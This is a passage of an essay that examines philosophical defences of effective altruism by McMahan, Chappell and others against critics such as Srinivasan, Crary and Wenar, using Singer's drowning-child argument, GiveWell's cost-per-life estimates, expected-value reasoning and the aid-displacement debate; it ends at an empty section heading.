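# How philosophers and writers defend effective altruism: Jeff McMahan, Richard Yetter Chappell, Scott Alexander and others

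## What effective altruists measure, and why critics object

Effective altruism is both the project of working out how best to help other people and then doing it, and the movement that pursues this project. Three of its main defenders, Jeff McMahan, Richard Yetter Chappell and Scott Alexander, defend rather different things. McMahan, a moral philosopher at Oxford, wrote an article in 2016 answering fellow philosophers who had attacked the movement. Chappell, who teaches philosophy at the University of Miami, defends the ideas more than the organisations. He argues in papers and a newsletter that everyone should share the basic aims, whatever they think of the details. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argues that people in rich countries have a basic duty to give. He also defends what the movement has done with the money, even after the 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange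 whose founder had been one of the movement's richest donors.

To find the best way to help, effective altruists often compare the options by putting numbers, sometimes very rough ones, on how much good each does. Much of the criticism is about those numbers.

### A project, and how it differs from utilitarianism

Utilitarianism, in its standard form, is the moral theory that an act is right only if no other act open to the person would produce more well-being. Critics often treat effective altruism as utilitarianism under a new name. William MacAskill, who helped found the movement, and Pummer call that a category mistake in their encyclopedia entry *Effective Altruism* (2020). Effective altruism is a project that people can choose to take up, for part of their lives or most of them, rather than a theory that is true or false. A nurse who gives a tenth of her salary to whichever charity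 prevents the most deaths, and spends the rest on her children, takes part in effective altruism even if she has no opinion about utilitarianism.

Most people think it wrong to lie, steal or harm someone even when doing so would produce more good overall. Philosophers call such prohibitions constraints. MacAskill and Pummer also include them in their definition of the project, which is to do the most good "without violating constraints", whereas utilitarianism has no such limit. Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, describes the project with this limit as "utilitarianism minus the controversial bits". He calls it beneficentrism, the view that promoting the general welfare should be among one's central life projects, whatever else morality includes.

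Effective altruism still has a lot in common with utilitarianism. MacAskill and Pummer tentatively describe the movement's aim as promoting well-being, with everyone's counted equally, which is also how utilitarians measure value. In *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes a thin version of effective altruism from a thick one. On the thin version, people should do the most good they can, but "good" is left open. On the thick version, good is measured by welfare, and people should maximise it, relying on cost-effectiveness analysis to do so. He thinks the thick version explains many of the movement's judgments.

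Which version should a critic attack? Chappell holds that questions about what actual effective altruists do are sociology, and of limited philosophical interest. The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein (2016), in *The Lessons of Effective Altruism*, takes nearly the opposite line: people who care so much about consequences should answer for all the consequences of their own movement, including those they never intended. A fair amount of the dispute comes down to this difference. On the narrower point MacAskill and Pummer seem plainly right, since people can reject utilitarianism and still pursue the project. Plenty do, according to David Edmonds, author of the history *Death in a Shallow Pond* (2025), in an interview for The New Republic's *What Happened to Effective Altruism?*

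### Singer's drowning child

The argument that set the movement going is about four decades older than the movement. In November 1971 poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people in East Bengal, and Peter Singer, a young Australian philosopher at Oxford, wrote an essay on what people in rich countries owed them. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argues roughly as follows:

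1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering by giving to famine relief, and much of what they would give up, such as new clothes bought to look well dressed, matters far less.
4. Therefore they ought to give, and it is wrong not to.

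Singer does not argue for premise 1 and tells readers who reject it that they need not read on. His argument depends mostly on premise 2. The word "comparable" there means that people must help only if they can do so without causing anything as bad, doing anything wrong in itself, or giving up a moral good of similar importance, so the premise does not justify robbing a bank to fund famine relief. He thinks a weaker version is also enough for his purpose: people ought to prevent something *very* bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant.

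The pond example illustrates the weaker version. Someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning in it. Wading in will muddy the walker's clothes (or expensive shoes, in Edmonds's telling), but nobody thinks muddy clothes matter much compared with a child's life.

Unlike the child in the pond, a refugee in Bengal is far away and has millions of other people who could help. Singer denies that either difference matters. Distance would be relevant if it made help unreliable, but relief workers on the spot can direct a donation almost as well as the donor could at home. And a walker who sees several other people standing around the pond doing nothing still has to wade in. A more careful version of the point about numbers is that if everyone in similar circumstances gave £5, the relief fund would have enough, so no one has to give more. Singer replies that this conclusion holds only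 if everyone else does give £5, and they don't.

Singer's argument has a stronger and a weaker version. Under the stronger premise, people should keep giving until another pound would cause them and their dependants as much suffering as it would relieve. Under the weaker one, they may stop once they would be giving up something morally significant, which leaves room to argue about what is significant. Both versions turn much of what people call charity into duty. MacAskill, Pummer and Chappell include no such duty in their definitions of effective altruism, so finding Singer too demanding is not in itself a reason to reject effective altruism.

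Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and a donor is less able to check it than the walker, who can see whether the child is out of the water. In November 2009, MacAskill and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher inspired by Singer, launched Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least 10 percent of their income to effective charities, and *A powerful community of effective givers* gives their number as 11,028. Two hedge-fund analysts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, had independently founded GiveWell in 2007 to find out which charities do the most good. The movement later considered a wider range of causes, and Chappell lists its present ones as global health and development, animal welfare, global catastrophic risks such as pandemics and AI, and the growth of the movement itself.

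### What it costs to save a life

Cost-effectiveness is the good done per unit of money or time spent. For programmes that mainly prevent deaths, the simplest measure is the cost of saving one life. GiveWell, in estimates that it first published in 2021 and updated in November 2025, gives these averages for its grants to four leading programmes from 2022 to 2024:

| Programme | Cost of delivery | Cost per life saved |
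|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child | $3,500 |
| Preventive malaria medicine | $7 per child | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | $146 per additional infant vaccinated | $4,500 |
| Malaria nets | $6 per net | $5,500 |

Donors often ask GiveWell why it costs $5,500 to save a life when a net costs $6. Its largest grant helps explain why. In May 2026, GiveWell approved $276 million for the Against Malaria Foundation, mostly to buy 92 million nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In its summary of the grant, *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), GiveWell expects the nets to prevent about 67,000 deaths, at a cost of roughly $4,100 each.

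GiveWell first subtracts the nets that another funder would have bought without its grant, so it credits its money with about 46 million additional nets rather than the full 92 million. It estimates that malaria would kill 0.88 percent of young children in these areas each year if they had no nets. In *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, it also estimates that a year of effective protection cuts a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24 to 56 percent, depending on the place. Together, these estimates imply two to five fewer deaths for every thousand children protected for a year. Nearly all of the thousand would have survived the year without a net. The nets also wear out, and fewer than half are still in good condition after 18 months.

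In September 2026 GiveWell described its cost-effectiveness numbers as "extremely rough" and warned readers not to take them literally. It rounds the cost of saving a life up to the nearest $500 because its models are not precise enough to distinguish programmes that differ by a few hundred dollars. Averages also hide a lot of variation. In March 2024 GiveWell made one grant for malaria medicine in Borno, Nigeria, at about $3,500 per life saved, and another for the same programme in Togo at $6,500.

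GiveWell compares programmes with a benchmark, the good done by giving cash to people who live on about $2.15 a day. In May 2026 it wanted grants to do at least 6 times as much good per dollar. Its best guess for the nets in the Congo grant was 16 times, but the middle half of its estimates ran from 5.4 to 20.8, so at least a quarter were below 6. Such a range also doesn't account for every mistake. In *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (2025), GiveWell conceded that in a few cases it had done too little research into whether people would have got nets, vaccines or medicine from somewhere else.

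Some of the inputs are moral judgments that no survey will settle. To compare a programme that prevents deaths with one that raises incomes, GiveWell needs an exchange rate between the two, and it acknowledges that this rate depends on philosophical values. Adding up benefits to different people is also contentious. MacAskill and Pummer suppose that preventing a mild headache is worth 0.01 units of well-being and preventing a death is worth 1,000. Simple addition then implies that sparing 200,001 people a headache does more good than saving two lives, which many people reject. Yet most people accept some adding up, and would save two million people from losing their legs rather than save two from death.

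Rough estimates of cost-effectiveness can still be useful when the differences between options are large enough. MacAskill and Pummer note that the US government typically values a life at around $9.5 million. Even if GiveWell's estimate for malaria nets were wrong by a factor of ten, nets would still look like an extraordinary bargain by that standard. But GiveWell's estimates are a poor guide to choosing between nets and vitamin A.

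### Expected value, and the case for a sure thing

GiveWell's estimates describe programmes with long records. Other projects may well achieve nothing. To compare these with safer projects, effective altruists calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

Suppose a donor can fund one of two projects that cost the same. One has a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. The other is certain to save 5.

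- Gamble: (0.01 × 1,000) + (0.99 × 0) = 10 lives
- Sure rescue: 1 × 5 = 5 lives

Going by expected value, the donor should take the gamble. Many people who understand the arithmetic would still choose the sure rescue. A donor who gambles will almost certainly save nobody, and five people will die whom the donor could have saved. One common defence of expected value is that luck evens out over many choices, but this doesn't help a donor who chooses only once, and here luck evens out slowly. A donor who took this gamble a hundred times would still have about a 37 percent chance of having saved no one, while a hundred sure rescues would save 500 people.

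The source of the 1 percent also matters. For an untried project, it is usually a credence, meaning how probable somebody thinks the outcome is, with no observed frequency to check it against. If the true chance is 0.5 percent, the two projects tie, and if it is lower, the sure rescue is better. It's hard to believe that anyone can reliably tell 1 percent from 0.5 percent in such a case.

Very small probabilities of very large benefits make people even more uneasy. MacAskill and Pummer mention an estimate that Earth could host around 10 million billion people over the next billion years. On that estimate, a project that cuts the risk of human extinction by one in a trillion saves 10,000 lives in expectation, twice as many as a programme certain to save 5,000 people now. They treat how to handle such cases as an open question within effective altruism.

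GiveWell's donors have faced a milder version of this choice. For three years, GiveWell offered one fund for donors who wanted the most certainty and another for those who wanted the highest-impact grants it could find, including some for pilots and research. In 2026, when it expected to grant more than $1 billion, GiveWell recommended the second fund to donors generally, mainly because it wanted the flexibility.

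### Four objections to the numbers

Some critics, including Alice Crary, deny that moral goods share a common scale. In an essay that Chappell quotes, Crary, Lori Gruen and Carol J. Adams argue that the movement's metrics cannot capture long-standing structural injustice.

Others object that measuring results leads effective altruists to favour whatever is easy to measure, a fault philosophers call measurability bias. Rubenstein finds that charity evaluators systematically prefer health programmes and cash transfers to political advocacy, whose effects are harder to measure and compare.

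Then there is the complaint that precise figures hide guesswork, which the philosopher Leif Wenar has made about GiveWell's claims of lives saved.

Some critics object to the impartial standpoint itself because it leaves out the person who has to act. Bernard Williams argued that utilitarianism cuts people off from the projects and attachments that make their lives their own, and later critics have made the same objection to effective altruism.

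## Jeff McMahan's reply to the philosophers, and the dispute over changing institutions

In 2015 and 2016 several philosophers attacked effective altruism in magazines and on websites. John Gray reviewed a book by Peter Singer, Amia Srinivasan reviewed one by William MacAskill, Lisa Herzog complained that the movement ignores institutions, and Nakul Krishna criticised it in a memoir of his graduate years at Oxford. McMahan (2016) answers all four in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*. McMahan thinks Martha Nussbaum had already made some of their objections, in an even more sneering tone, when she reviewed Peter Unger's *Living High and Letting Die* in the 1990s. Unger, a philosopher, argued in that book that affluent people must give away most of what they have.

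The short article defends the impartial idea that each person has strong reason to help strangers, whatever everyone else is doing. It contains little about measurement, and almost nothing in it addresses critics who think GiveWell's figures are guesswork or that no figure can capture injustice.

### The integrity objection

McMahan starts by separating effective altruism from utilitarianism. MacAskill and Pummer do this with a definition, but McMahan does it by looking at the arguments that first persuaded people. Singer began with the reaction nearly everyone has to the drowning child and asked his readers to be consistent. Unger argued in a similar way and said explicitly that he wasn't relying on a particular moral theory. Neither assumed that everyone's well-being must count equally. So a critic who refutes utilitarianism still has to show where Singer and Unger went wrong.

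This puts the burden of proof in the right place, but it doesn't answer the critics' main objection, which comes from Bernard Williams. Utilitarianism holds people responsible for harms they could have prevented as well as for harms they cause. It also gives a person's own projects and friendships no more weight than anyone else's. Suppose a woman has spent ten years building up a small theatre. On the utilitarian view, she should close it as soon as her time would do more good elsewhere. Her disappointment counts, but only as much as a stranger's would. Williams thought that anyone who accepted this would be giving up everything that makes life worth living. Unger's premises aren't utilitarian, but a woman he convinced to give away most of her money might lose her theatre too.

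Srinivasan illustrates the objection with an everyday example. She says you should console a bereaved friend because she is your friend, not because you have already done enough good elsewhere.

### Would the same excuse cover killing?

McMahan replies that the integrity objection would excuse too much. If having his own life to lead can excuse a man for not saving a stranger, it should also excuse him for killing her when killing her matters as much to him as avoiding the rescue would, and hardly anyone would accept that.

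The obvious answer is that killing someone is worse than letting her die. If the reason not to kill is much stronger than the reason to save, a personal sacrifice large enough to justify letting someone die can still be far too small to justify killing. McMahan doesn't discuss this answer, although Srinivasan seems to hold something like it. In a passage he quotes, she says that people shouldn't deal in subprime mortgages even if the good effects would outweigh the bad, because what they do with their lives matters morally. On her view, then, people who reason from the first-person standpoint may favor their friends but must also refrain from some harms.

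Two other philosophers had fought over this ground in the 1980s. In a book first published in 1982, Scheffler (1994) proposed that people may give their own interests up to M times the weight of anyone else's. They may do what they prefer, rather than what would be best overall, as long as:

loss to others ≤ M × cost to themselves of doing what is best

Suppose a stranger's death is 1,000 times as great a loss as losing $10,000. Most people think they may keep $10,000 even if it would have saved a stranger, but the formula permits this only if M is at least 1,000. Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, pointed out that the same M would let a man kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000, because the loss is again one death, the gain is again $10,000, and the formula doesn't distinguish between causing a loss and allowing it. If M is low enough to protect the uncle, everyone must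 pay $10,000 to save a stranger.

Scheffler answered in a later essay, which he added to the 1994 edition. He first denies that the sacrifices are equal. A man who kills for an inheritance gets fear, shame and perhaps prison along with the money, so he gives up very little by leaving his uncle alone. This seems to let off a murderer with no conscience, but Scheffler replies that some of the penalties, such as prison, don't depend on having one. He also argues that a world in which people routinely killed for gain would be catastrophic, far worse than one in which they merely kept their money. But no single murder produces that world, so the argument supports a general rule against killing for gain better than it supports a verdict on a single murder.

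His other suggestion is to build the limit into the permission itself, so that people may favour their own interests but not by harming others. One reason for this limit is that a rule against harming is easier to teach and obey than a duty to prevent harm. Scheffler finds this fairly persuasive, but he accepts that others may not, and that for them it remains an open question why the permission should take this form.

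McMahan's argument therefore defeats fewer opponents than he suggests. It works against anyone who thinks that "it's my life" is enough by itself, but not against someone who combines a permission to favour oneself with a constraint against harming others, as ordinary morality does. Kagan grants that such a constraint would protect the uncle. People who hold this view still have to explain why harming is so much worse than failing to help, which philosophers have found surprisingly hard. But effective altruists have to give much the same explanation, since MacAskill and Pummer include constraints in their own definitions of effective altruism.

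### Common opinion and contempt

Gray repeatedly objects that Singer's conclusions depart from what most people believe. For most people, he says, living ethically isn't about doing the most good. McMahan replies that this is true but largely irrelevant. Slave drivers also acted in line with majority opinion, and people ridiculed early abolitionists and campaigners for women's suffrage. When McMahan examines common moral beliefs, he usually finds them confused and inconsistent.

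McMahan is right that a majority can be wrong, but he also has to rely on common beliefs. Singer's argument can persuade only people who already think the walker must save the drowning child. In a later essay, *Doing Good and Doing the Best* (2018), McMahan rejects one conclusion because he finds it "impossible to believe". If a reader is equally sure that the walker must save the child and that she may keep most of her own salary, consistency may require her to give up one of those beliefs, but it doesn't determine which.

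In the 2016 article, McMahan also argues that the critics' tone suggests bad faith, because they mock people who devote their lives to relieving poverty, a goal the critics share. This is his weakest argument. A sneering review can contain a sound objection, and he himself complains that the critics argue ad hominem.

### What one person can do about institutions

Nussbaum tried to refute Unger by imagining that everyone took his advice, which she said would result in a world ruled by Oxfam. McMahan helped Unger write the published reply, though only Unger signed it. They said that Unger was addressing an individual reader's conscience in the world as it is, where most affluent people would go on giving almost nothing.

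Srinivasan turned this into a general charge. She calls effective altruism "profoundly individualistic" because effective altruists take the world as given and ask what one more person can do in it. As a result, she argues, they never ask what communities, classes and states could do together to change the institutions that keep people poor. Herzog makes a similar version of this institutional critique, arguing that human beings designed those institutions and are collectively responsible for reforming them.

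McMahan accepts much of the description but denies that it describes a fault. "I am neither a community nor a state," he writes. A person can decide only what she herself will do, given what others will in fact do. She may choose to work on reform, although her chance of making a difference may be much lower. McMahan thinks both reform and direct help are needed, so people should divide the labour. Nobody condemns a doctor for treating the victims of a war instead of working on the causes of war. He also suspects that people who come to see poverty as a problem for states will be content to leave it to them.

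The example of the doctor is a good answer to anyone who thinks that giving to charity is self-indulgent while the system stays as it is. It is less useful to a donor deciding whether $5,000 would do more good funding another doctor or another peace campaigner. Reform's lower chance of success doesn't settle that choice, because a successful reform might help far more people.

### Lifeguards and fence-builders

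The philosopher Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, takes up the donor's question with a bigger version of Singer's pond. Hundreds of children are drowning in an enormous lake, and more keep falling in while the town organises volunteers to fence it off. A volunteer can help with the fence or work as a lifeguard. She will save several children as a lifeguard but make no real difference at the fence, because there will be either enough builders without her or too few even with her. Freiman concludes that she should spend all her volunteer hours as a lifeguard. If politics is like the fence, it would be wrong to give it any of the time and money that a person sets aside for helping others.

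Freiman uses the case to answer Brian Leiter, a philosopher sympathetic to Marx. Leiter suggests that if all of Singer's followers put their money and effort into radical political change, they would do far more good than they do through charity. Freiman grants this for the sake of argument but denies that it gives any one of them a reason to join in. We would starve if everyone became a neurosurgeon, but that is no objection to becoming one. He also quotes Brian Berkey, another defender of effective altruism, who argues that even if a revolution would be good, joining it is a poor use of anyone's time while there are far too few revolutionaries.

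The weak point is the premise that one more builder makes no difference. The town could be exactly one builder short. That may be unlikely, but a volunteer usually can't rule it out. Suppose she would save 5 children as a lifeguard, a finished fence would save 1,000, and there is a 1 percent chance that her help decides whether the town finishes it. She then saves 10 children in expectation by building, twice as many as by lifeguarding. If the chance is one in a million, she saves a thousandth of a child by building, and Freiman is plainly right. So his verdict about the lake depends on the odds he assumes. People who prefer a sure rescue to a gamble may agree with him anyway, but an effective altruist who goes by expected value can't give that reason.

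Freiman reasons this way himself elsewhere in the paper. He imagines donors who each pledge $5,000 to a campaign for looser immigration rules. The campaign collects the money only if pledges reach $10 million, enough to win the reform. Otherwise the donors keep their money and receive a $200 bonus. As the total approaches $10 million, he says, the rising chance that a pledge will secure the reform and save thousands of lives is worth more than saving one life. In a footnote he also cites several writers, including MacAskill, who think that voting in a swing state can do a great deal of good, though Freiman and Jason Brennan have argued against them elsewhere.

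He thinks effective altruists should back political reforms when those would do the most good, such as more public money for preventing pandemics. He disagrees with Leiter and Srinivasan mostly about which reforms have a decent chance of succeeding. He credits GiveWell's donors with saving 200,000 lives for $2 billion, and asks the radicals for evidence that the same money would have done more in anti-capitalist politics. That seems a fair request, although people dispute whether anyone can estimate the odds of systemic change.

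Freiman also needs a moral premise: even if people may keep their money, once they decide to give they must give where it does the most good. McMahan came to doubt this. His 2018 essay examines, among other cases, an example of Kagan's in which someone risks her life to enter a burning building and finds a child and a caged bird. She can carry only one out. McMahan argues that she must take the child, because she has already run the risk and saving the child now requires little or no further sacrifice. But if the child and the bird are near different entrances, she must choose before she runs any risk. If she may stay outside, it is hard to explain why she may not go in to save the bird. Most donors are in this second position, since they choose a charity before they give.

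McMahan calls himself an advocate of effective altruism and expects his conclusion to disappoint other advocates. He suggests that they might do better to argue that morality requires people to give much more than they suppose. In *The Ethics of Giving Part Three*, the forum reviewer kbog (2018) thought McMahan should have started with that argument, by denying that people may keep their money.

### Aid that weakens governments

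The philosophers' criticisms did not change McMahan's view of effective altruism, but he found some criticisms from development economics "quite forceful". He cites Angus Deaton's book *The Great Escape* and Emily Clough's essay *Effective Altruism's Blind Spot*. As he summarises this work, charities can get in the way of governments that might have done the job better. By relieving the worst misery, aid may keep popular anger at a level that a dictator can contain. And when foreigners pay for what a government should be providing, the dictator can spend his own revenue on weapons and soldiers. If these criticisms are right, some of effective altruists' donations do less good than they think, or even do harm, so they can't dismiss the criticisms as a clash of moral theories.

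The claim about government money is the easiest to check. Batniji and Bendavid (2013), in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, describe an analysis by Lu and colleagues of health aid from 1995 to 2006, which found that governments spent at least 43 cents less of their own money on health for every extra dollar of aid. Each dollar therefore raised aid and government health spending combined by at most 57 cents. *Public financing, external assistance and household health payments* notes that other researchers contested the finding. Members of the original team defended it, though Murray, Dieleman and colleagues (2013), in *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed*, also called for better data and methods. The debate is mainly about aid given to governments, so it applies less directly to a charity that buys malaria nets. A government that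 spends less on health may also spend the difference on schools rather than the military.

The recent American cuts provide a rough test of what happens when aid falls. The United States planned to reduce its foreign assistance by 67 percent in 2025 alone, according to estimates reported by Euronews (2025). If aid had been crowding out government spending, governments should have restored some of their own funding once aid was cut. Nigeria approved an extra $200 million for health, about a third of its likely loss of health aid, which *Tracking development assistance for health, 1990–2030* puts near $597 million. If the effect that Lu and colleagues found worked equally in reverse, Nigeria would have added at least $257 million. The actual figure is not very far from that, but it reflects one country's budget decision, and the money may not all arrive.

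Elsewhere the response has been uneven. An early analysis by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, found that a few countries, including Ethiopia, had responded meaningfully, while conflict had held others back. Think Global Health's *One Year Post-USAID, Global Health Funding Stuck in Limbo* reports this and adds that Niger's government put military spending first as the country grew less stable. Niger doesn't fit easily with the theory that aid pays for soldiers, since the army still took priority when aid fell. Devex's *Can Africa tax its way out of a health funding crisis?* reports that Uganda is borrowing to fill its funding gap. These spending figures can't show whether aid keeps dictators in power, which is the most serious of the charges.

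They do bear on what a donor should expect if she stops giving so that governments will take over. In Nigeria, the government's first response replaced less than half of the lost money. Governments may do more over time. The United States has signed agreements for 2026 to 2030 in which recipient governments promise to pay a growing share of their health costs. But African governments promised in 2001 to spend 15 percent of their budgets on health. In 2024, they spent about 7 percent on average, according to Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements*.

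## Richard Yetter Chappell on using rough numbers with judgment

McMahan came to doubt that donors must choose the charity that does the most good. Chappell thinks effective altruism doesn't need this requirement. In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, he claims only that taking part in the project is good, and morally better than not taking part. Some acts go beyond duty, and some of these are better than others. A man who gives $1,000 to a good charity when he could have given it to a better one has made a practical mistake. He still deserves praise, and others shouldn't criticise him unless the waste is egregious.

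Beneficentrism is therefore much less demanding than Singer's view. Chappell adds, though, that a badly chosen gift is harder to excuse than a small one, because donors have to sacrifice something to give more, but usually not to choose better.

He defends the movement's more controversial ideas in the same modest way. He thinks earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate more, can be a good choice if the job is permissible, because helping people indirectly is still helping them. Whatever people think of a system that produces billionaires, he argues, they should prefer billionaires to spend their money on helping others effectively. He also supports longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, partly because he thinks distance in time matters no more than distance in space.

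### A dilemma for critics who want systemic change

Critics say that effective altruists neglect political reform because its results are hard to measure. Chappell replies that if measurability bias does harm, anyone trying to do the most good has a reason to correct for it. Effective altruists already fund work to prevent human extinction, though nobody can measure the value of that work in a trial. He asks why they can't estimate the harms of racism if they can estimate the loss of humanity's entire future. Even without a trial, someone who thinks the civil rights movement vastly improved society can cite that history as a reason to expect a lot from similar activism now.

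He then argues that if the critics' total evidence suggests that working for systemic change is a better bet than the safer options, effective altruists should work for systemic change. If it doesn't, he argues, the critics have no basis for calling it the better option.

Srinivasan asked how anyone could put a value and a probability on a revolution that would leave the world, and perhaps people themselves, unrecognisable. Chappell answers that someone with no idea whether a revolution would do good has little reason to join one, especially if joining means passing up a chance to save a life. This is a strong reply to revolutionaries who promise better results, but a weaker one to people who join because they think the present system wrongs others and that they have a duty to those people to resist it. Chappell suggests that such people could meet their special duties first and then take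 up effective altruism, though he doubts that justice should always come first.

The dilemma also can't show that effective altruist organisations weigh the evidence well. Crary's *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021) examines Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities. In 2019 at least eight of its recommended groups worked on farmed animals. Six of the eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, and two focused more on changing the system. The evaluator said it was more confident in its assessments of short-term welfare reforms. Either measurability bias or an unbiased judgment that welfare reforms are the better bet would produce ratings like these. To tell which, someone would have to check whether the groups seeking bigger changes later did better than the evaluator had expected.

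In 2023 Crary, Adams and Gruen published *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, a volume of essays criticizing effective altruism. Several contributors complain that they have lost out on funding because donors now follow the movement's principles. Chappell thinks people in that position would resent the principles even if they were correct. He may be right, but activists who lose funding are also well placed to notice what a rating system leaves out.

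### Schooling 100 children or 1,000

In 2016 the magazine *Third Sector* reported that Mark Goldring, then chief executive of Oxfam GB, thought it would be wrong to run all of Oxfam's programmes on effective altruist lines. The same money might get only a few children into school in South Sudan and many more in Bangladesh, but he didn't want to abandon the South Sudanese.

Chappell supposes that Oxfam must choose between sending 100 children to school in South Sudan and another 1,000 in Bangladesh. Oxfam can't help everyone, so it will leave some children out of school either way, but choosing South Sudan would leave out 900 more. Chappell suspects that people who feel better about helping in both countries are counting groups when they should be counting children.

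One could object that choosing the country where aid costs less gives the South Sudanese children no chance, through no fault of their own. Chappell asks why being born in the cheaper country shouldn't count as a lottery already held. But birth happens only once, so a charity that follows costs may pass over the same children every year, while drawing lots each year would give them another chance. Chappell concedes that critics could base an interesting objection on fairness, but says they still need to develop it.

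When Chappell posted a draft online, a reader complained that he had misread Goldring. Chappell had written that Goldring seemed to imply it didn't matter how many children went without help as long as some in each country received it. The reader thought Goldring was really concerned with need. Chappell promised to reword the sentence, and it does not appear in the final paper. But his reply to Goldring there is still mostly about groups, even though *Third Sector* had reported Goldring's worry about excluding the people who most need help.

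But the numbers can take need into account. If schooling matters more for a child who is worse off, it would have to matter more than ten times as much for the 100 children to outweigh the 1,000. The same reader offered a closer case, a choice between 800 girls and 1,000 boys in Bangladesh, where the girls face more barriers. Anyone who gives a girl's schooling more than 1.25 times the weight of a boy's should choose the girls. Plenty of people would accept that, but a weight of more than ten is much harder to defend.

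### Counting shrimp as zero

Chappell (2024), in *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think*, begins with his own $1,000 donation to the Shrimp Welfare Project, which he made on an estimate that each dollar prevents about 500 hours of severe suffering. He argues that donors have to choose where to give even if nobody can precisely compare a shrimp's suffering with a person's. If they refuse to estimate, they will go by their feelings, and because hardly anyone feels for shrimp, the shrimp will in effect count for nothing. He thinks a rough estimate is likely to be closer to the truth than zero.

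The weak step is the inference that a donor who made no estimate for shrimp counted them as zero. Suppose she gives $5,000 to malaria nets in the hope of saving a child. At 500 hours per dollar, she has passed up the chance to prevent 2.5 million hours of shrimp suffering, or about 285 years. She may think this matters less than a child's life without assigning shrimp any number. Judges do something similar when they weigh a defendant's remorse against the harm he did. Still, she needed the arithmetic to know how much suffering she was weighing. Chappell also mentions that the true figure might be ten times higher, and the donor may feel less sure about 2,850 years.

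Chappell narrowed his claim when readers questioned it. He agreed that putting numbers on everything can cause practical problems and that people should discount poorly supported figures. He was arguing against the view that some values can't be quantified even in principle.

### Is there such a thing as the "most good"?

Crary does object in principle. She argues that effective altruists judge actions by how good their outcomes are, as if people could rank outcomes from a neutral standpoint outside morality. Following the philosopher Philippa Foot, she holds that concern for other people's well-being is one aim within morality, and that a different aim, such as giving people what they are owed, sometimes comes first. She denies that the loss to someone's well-being in such cases makes the result morally worse.

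Suppose a landlord owes a former tenant a $500 deposit and could relieve more suffering by sending the money to a famine fund. On Crary's view, he should repay the tenant, and it makes no sense to add that by doing so he has failed to do the most good.

Chappell could accept much of this. Beneficentrism leaves room for debts and other duties, so it mainly needs comparisons between ways of helping people. Crary allows that talk of good outcomes makes sense when helping people is the right aim, so a donor can still ask whether malaria nets or vitamin A would save more children. Her argument is stronger when the choice is between nets and a campaign against police violence. Some people support such a campaign because they think justice requires it, and they needn't agree that the two should be compared by their effects on well-being.

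On *Open to Debate*, Crary (2024) added that effective altruists use "reason" and "evidence" in a technical sense, tied to randomised trials or something similar and to the metrics of welfare economics. Chappell rejects that restriction on evidence, but he understands effective altruism as promoting well-being.

### Suspending judgment

Another reader of the shrimp essay pointed out that rough estimates and gut feeling aren't the only options. A person could suspend judgment about how her actions will affect everyone who will ever live, and decide on other grounds, such as a moral view that doesn't depend on total effects.

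Chappell (2025) answers this in *Rule high stakes in, not out*. She should give some credence to being clueless about the far future, and some to the view that things like education and good government tend to turn out well. Cluelessness gives her no guidance either way, so the second view should decide the matter. In an online exchange, Chappell compares this with our reasonable expectation that the inventor of the paperclip increased the number of paperclip-shaped things that will ever exist. He thinks any principle that forbids this expectation would rule out almost every contestable belief.

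A commenter on the 2025 post replied that the argument fails if her expectations are imprecise. Suppose the most she can say is that a project's total effect lies between a million lives lost and a million saved. A modest reason for optimism moves that range slightly, but zero is still well inside it. Paperclips are also an easy case, because inventing one affects the number of paperclips far more directly than saving a child affects the next million years. Suspending judgment therefore looks coherent. But a donor who does so can still compare how many children two programmes will save this decade, which is enough for many donors.

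### Wenar and GiveWell's hedges

In a 2024 article for *Wired*, Wenar quoted GiveWell's own warnings about its figures, such as "very rough guess" and "very limited data", as though they were damaging admissions. Chappell replied in a companion essay on using numbers with good judgment. He thinks critics like Wenar assume that people must either obey numbers blindly or ignore them, so they read any published figure as a claim to certainty. GiveWell treats its estimates as one input among several and tells readers how uncertain they are.

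A commenter objected that people usually repeat the cost of saving a life without a range. Another compared the figure to a mechanic's estimate, where a customer quoted $1,000 should expect that the bill might be $1,200 but would have a right to be upset at $2,000. By that standard, Wenar is partly right. GiveWell's estimates for the Congo nets covered a wide range, which few readers would guess from a single cost per life, though GiveWell does publish the range.

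Wenar also complained that charity evaluators play down the harm that aid can do. People have fished with insecticide-treated bed nets and depleted their food supply, and bandits have killed guards protecting money for a cash programme. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, agreed that evaluators should disclose such harms and include them in their calculations. According to Longterm Wiki's *Leif Wenar's Criticisms of Effective Altruism*, Pettigrew was more sceptical of Wenar's larger charge that effective altruism is fundamentally flawed because donors don't answer to the communities they try to help. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog thought much of Wenar's article just listed random downsides of aid and falsely accused effective altruists of ignoring them.

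Chappell's middle position is easiest to accept when the differences are huge. If training one guide dog costs $50,000 and restoring the sight of someone with trachoma costs $50, restoring sight would still be the better use of money even if the figures were badly wrong. But he would reject a calculation that favoured murder or nuclear war, much as he would reject a proof that 1 = 0, even before finding the mistake.

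Good judgment offers less clear guidance for cases in between. A reader who finds the shrimp figures absurd could reject them in the same way. Chappell would say that strange conclusions aren't always improbable, and that people should reflect carefully before assigning a probability near zero. Two careful people could follow this sensible advice and still disagree about shrimp.

### How far to discount a weak estimate

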